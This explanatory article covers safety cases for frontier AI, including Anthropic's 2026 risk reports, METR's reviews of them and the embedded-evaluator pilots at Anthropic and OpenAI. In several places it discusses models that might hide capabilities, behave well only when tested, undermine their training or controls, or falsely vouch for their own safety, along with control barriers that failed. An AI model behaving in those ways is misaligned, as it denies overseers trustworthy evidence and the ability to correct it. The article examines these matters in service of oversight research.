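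Inability is the easiest of these to argue, but it stops being true as models improve. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Carmen Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) therefore applies methods that engineers had developed for monitoring machines to AI models. Developers link each claim to safety performance indicators and write rules that software uses to check whether the argument is still consistent. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the software marks the affected claims, and people revise the argument or restrict the model. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrate this on an argument that a model cannot give attackers much help with hacking.

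Suppose the argument assumes that the model solves fewer than 20% of a set of hacking tasks. It solves 12% at release, but six months later someone finds a better way to prompt it, and it solves 27%. The model hasn't changed, but the claim of inability no longer holds, and the developers need a different argument, perhaps that a filter blocks hacking requests. The indicator is useful only to the extent that the tasks resemble real attacks, so the score might not change if the model became good at deceiving employees over the phone.

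*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers templates for a wider range of arguments. One template compares a new system with the one it replaces, for cases in which nobody knows the right answers. The paper applies it to an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts. Nobody can check which bid was best, so the safety case has to argue that the AI does no worse than the existing process. This shows that the AI is safe enough only if the existing process was, and Lee and colleagues observe that such baselines have often never been certified.

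Another pattern deals with updates. A government agency may build its system on a language model that a company maintains and changes without notice, so the agency cannot freeze the configuration that its safety case covers. The warehouse robot's makers would have the same problem if their brake supplier could replace the brakes without telling them.

In the review process that Lee and colleagues propose, developers would build the safety case with one tool, and a government body or accredited third party would use another to check that it is complete, that the evidence is authentic and that the controls still work. A registry would keep the approved versions so that oversight bodies could compare systems and trace changes. This is mostly a design for institutions that do not exist yet. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their templates' categories of claims, arguments and evidence describe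 current practice and often overlap, so a reviewer cannot expect every safety case to fit them neatly or use them as a checklist. They also regard classical safety-case reasoning as insufficient on its own for these systems.

### What AI developers publish

AI laws have so far required less than the offshore regulations that followed the Piper Alpha disaster, which barred operators from starting work until the regulator had accepted their safety case. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model. OpenAI wrote its frontier governance framework to meet the baseline requirements of both the Act and the code.

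Anthropic's risk reports come closest to a public safety case. One part of the August *Risk Report* (2026) addresses misalignment, the risk that the company's models pursue aims their developers did not intend. This part has eight numbered claims, a core argument that connects them, and a list of limitations. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong capabilities that they hide from testers. Claim 7 is that the analysis of possible threats is sufficient, which corresponds to a safety engineer's claim that the list of hazards is complete.

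Claim 3 is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". It rests on four weaker sub-claims. Experience with earlier models and the results of alignment tests each make such misalignment "unlikely". Anthropic's knowledge of the training processes and its experience with training that researchers deliberately designed to produce bad behaviour each make it "somewhat unlikely".

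The four sub-claims together support the stronger claim only if their evidence does not fail for a shared reason. If a model recognises tests and behaves well in them, at least the evidence from observing its behaviour could all fail together. Anthropic lists this possibility among its limitations.

Anthropic has also used the reports to revise its risk ratings. The August report is 186 pages long and covers February to July, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the computer security blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also changed an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons after finding a gap in one of its automatic filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. During that time, the published argument relied on a safeguard that was not fully working, and outside readers had no way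 to know.

### How METR checked one claim

Outsiders have most closely examined the part of Anthropic's reports about how much AI is speeding up AI research. If models can do much of the work of building their successors, capabilities may grow faster than safeguards, so Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for such an acceleration.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed this argument twice. In May, METR (2026) examined the February report, in which Anthropic put the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research at "very low". The evidence included a survey of Anthropic's own staff about what the model could do for them. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse. The summary also counted a missing answer as a negative one in one place. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone, but it agreed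 because evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests, supported the conclusion.

A safety case should expose faults such as a true conclusion with inadequate evidence. This fault does little harm while the conclusion stays true, but the same survey would have given little warning once it became false.

By August, Anthropic was less confident. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was more doubtful. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below a factor of two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that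 one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's staff, wrote separately that she thought the threshold had been crossed.

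METR published its own estimate the same day in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for some 80% of the acceleration.

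| Basis of the estimate | Rate compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
| Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index with all developers' models included | 1.4 |

The uncertainty is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The more important fault was that the public wording hid a doubt that Anthropic had recorded privately. METR could find and report this only because it saw both versions and its agreement allowed it to publish.

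### What reviewers may publish

METR has worked for Anthropic under several sets of terms, and Anthropic's control over the published text varied considerably even within three months.

| Published in 2026 | What METR worked from | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September: a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and some tests of its own | It could edit the summary, and METR approved the result |
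| October: the misalignment part of the August report | The internal version of the report | It could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| November: the acceleration of AI research | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | It could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |

The first row comes from METR (2026) and the second from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). A veto can affect a review even if it is never used, because reviewers who want to be published may soften their criticism in advance. Readers cannot tell whether this happened, although Jurkovic and colleagues report that they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review.

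METR had the most freedom under the November terms, but its readers saw the least evidence. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, while Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR about what the missing evidence shows.

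This problem is hard to avoid because details of how a company speeds up its research are commercially valuable, and publishing them could add to the risk that the report is about. Aircraft makers also keep their safety cases confidential, but a government authority reads them and has the legal power to refuse approval.

### Embedded assessors

The November review came out of a new arrangement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. The French technology journalist Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot block their publications. It can, however, require some redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and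 the consultancy Accenture.

Outside testers used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this is not enough, because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and the worst accidents might happen then. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model. Testers who see only the finished model cannot check these procedures, much as an assessor who only drives a car cannot check how its maker handles reports of faults.

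On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the research company Goodfire and the nonprofit laboratory Transluce. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for signs that models try to undermine their own training or the controls placed on them. Apollo Research made it a condition that it could publicly explain the limits of its work.

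Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce's staff may use several models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They may also read selected internal tests and OpenAI's safety case documents. OpenAI approves the staff, pays for computing but not for the work, and decides on any request for further access.

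Transluce writes its own report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which the public already knows least about and which Apollo Research considers most in need of outside checks. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The complete report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes to that committee.

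OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but judged in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the pilot did not meet Altman's commitment. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

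Even full access would not satisfy some critics. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written in September, a month before Anthropic's announcement, argues that METR has too few staff, is not independent, and has only authority that Anthropic could withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the audit. Embedded evaluators also have less power than the supervisors that regulators place in banks, to whom Anthropic's chief executive had compared them. A bank cannot send its supervisor away, and the supervisor's agency can impose penalties.

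METR publicly contradicted the company hosting it in its November reviews, which answers part of this criticism but not the point about authority. If METR had found the risk unacceptable, it could have published that conclusion, but nothing in the arrangement would have obliged Anthropic to stop.

### Does the method suit systems that nobody fully understands?

The robot's makers can calculate its stopping distance from its speed and its brakes, but no comparable formula predicts what a language model will do from its training. As Lee and colleagues explain, developers train a model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and discover its abilities afterwards. To build a fault tree, engineers need a list of parts and the ways each can fail, and they have neither in a usable form for a neural network. The remaining evidence comes mostly from tests, which support a safety claim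 only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

Dykstra also notes that traditional assurance assumes that people direct the analysis and that the system under study has no part in it, whereas AI agents now write code, run tests and summarise the results, including results about themselves. In one section of Anthropic's August report, Claude reviews the risk assessment of Claude models. Such a review may catch mistakes, but the model's opinion would be worthless if it had the hidden aims that the assessment is meant to rule out. Dykstra adds that human colleagues who approve something can be questioned and punished, but when an AI system approves it, nobody is responsible unless people have arranged for someone to be.

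Supporters of safety cases can accept all this and still want one. Lee and colleagues value stating explicit claims and comparing them with a baseline, because debates about AI risks often rest on little evidence about how severe the risks are. Dykstra wants people to write down what they do not know, what they assume and who is responsible, all of which a good safety case should contain. He does not ask for full understanding.

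Supporters can also base the argument on the model's surroundings instead of the model itself. Engineers understand network barriers, access rights and filters much better than they understand neural networks. If these controls would contain even a badly behaved model, the safety case need not explain how the model works, just as the water heater's monitor removes the need to analyse the heater's neural network. This seems the most promising way to transfer the method. But these controls also fail in familiar ways. Anthropic's test environment, which was meant to be isolated, had an open internet connection for months, and its filter had a gap for eleven months. An ordinary safety engineer could have found either fault without knowing anything about neural networks.

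A water heater monitor also has a simple limit to enforce, and it doesn't have to handle attempts to get around that limit. The barriers for an AI model must cover more possible actions as the model becomes more capable, so a safety argument that works for one model may not work for its successor.

How well outsiders can review such an argument depends on what it claims. Anthropic's claim about the pace of its research was measurable, and METR could recalculate it from internal figures. The claim that hidden misalignment is very unlikely is not based on such figures, and Jurkovic and colleagues, who reviewed that part of the report in October, had only Anthropic's own document to work from. Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI may show whether more access helps, since its team will look for the same kind of problem in the training runs.
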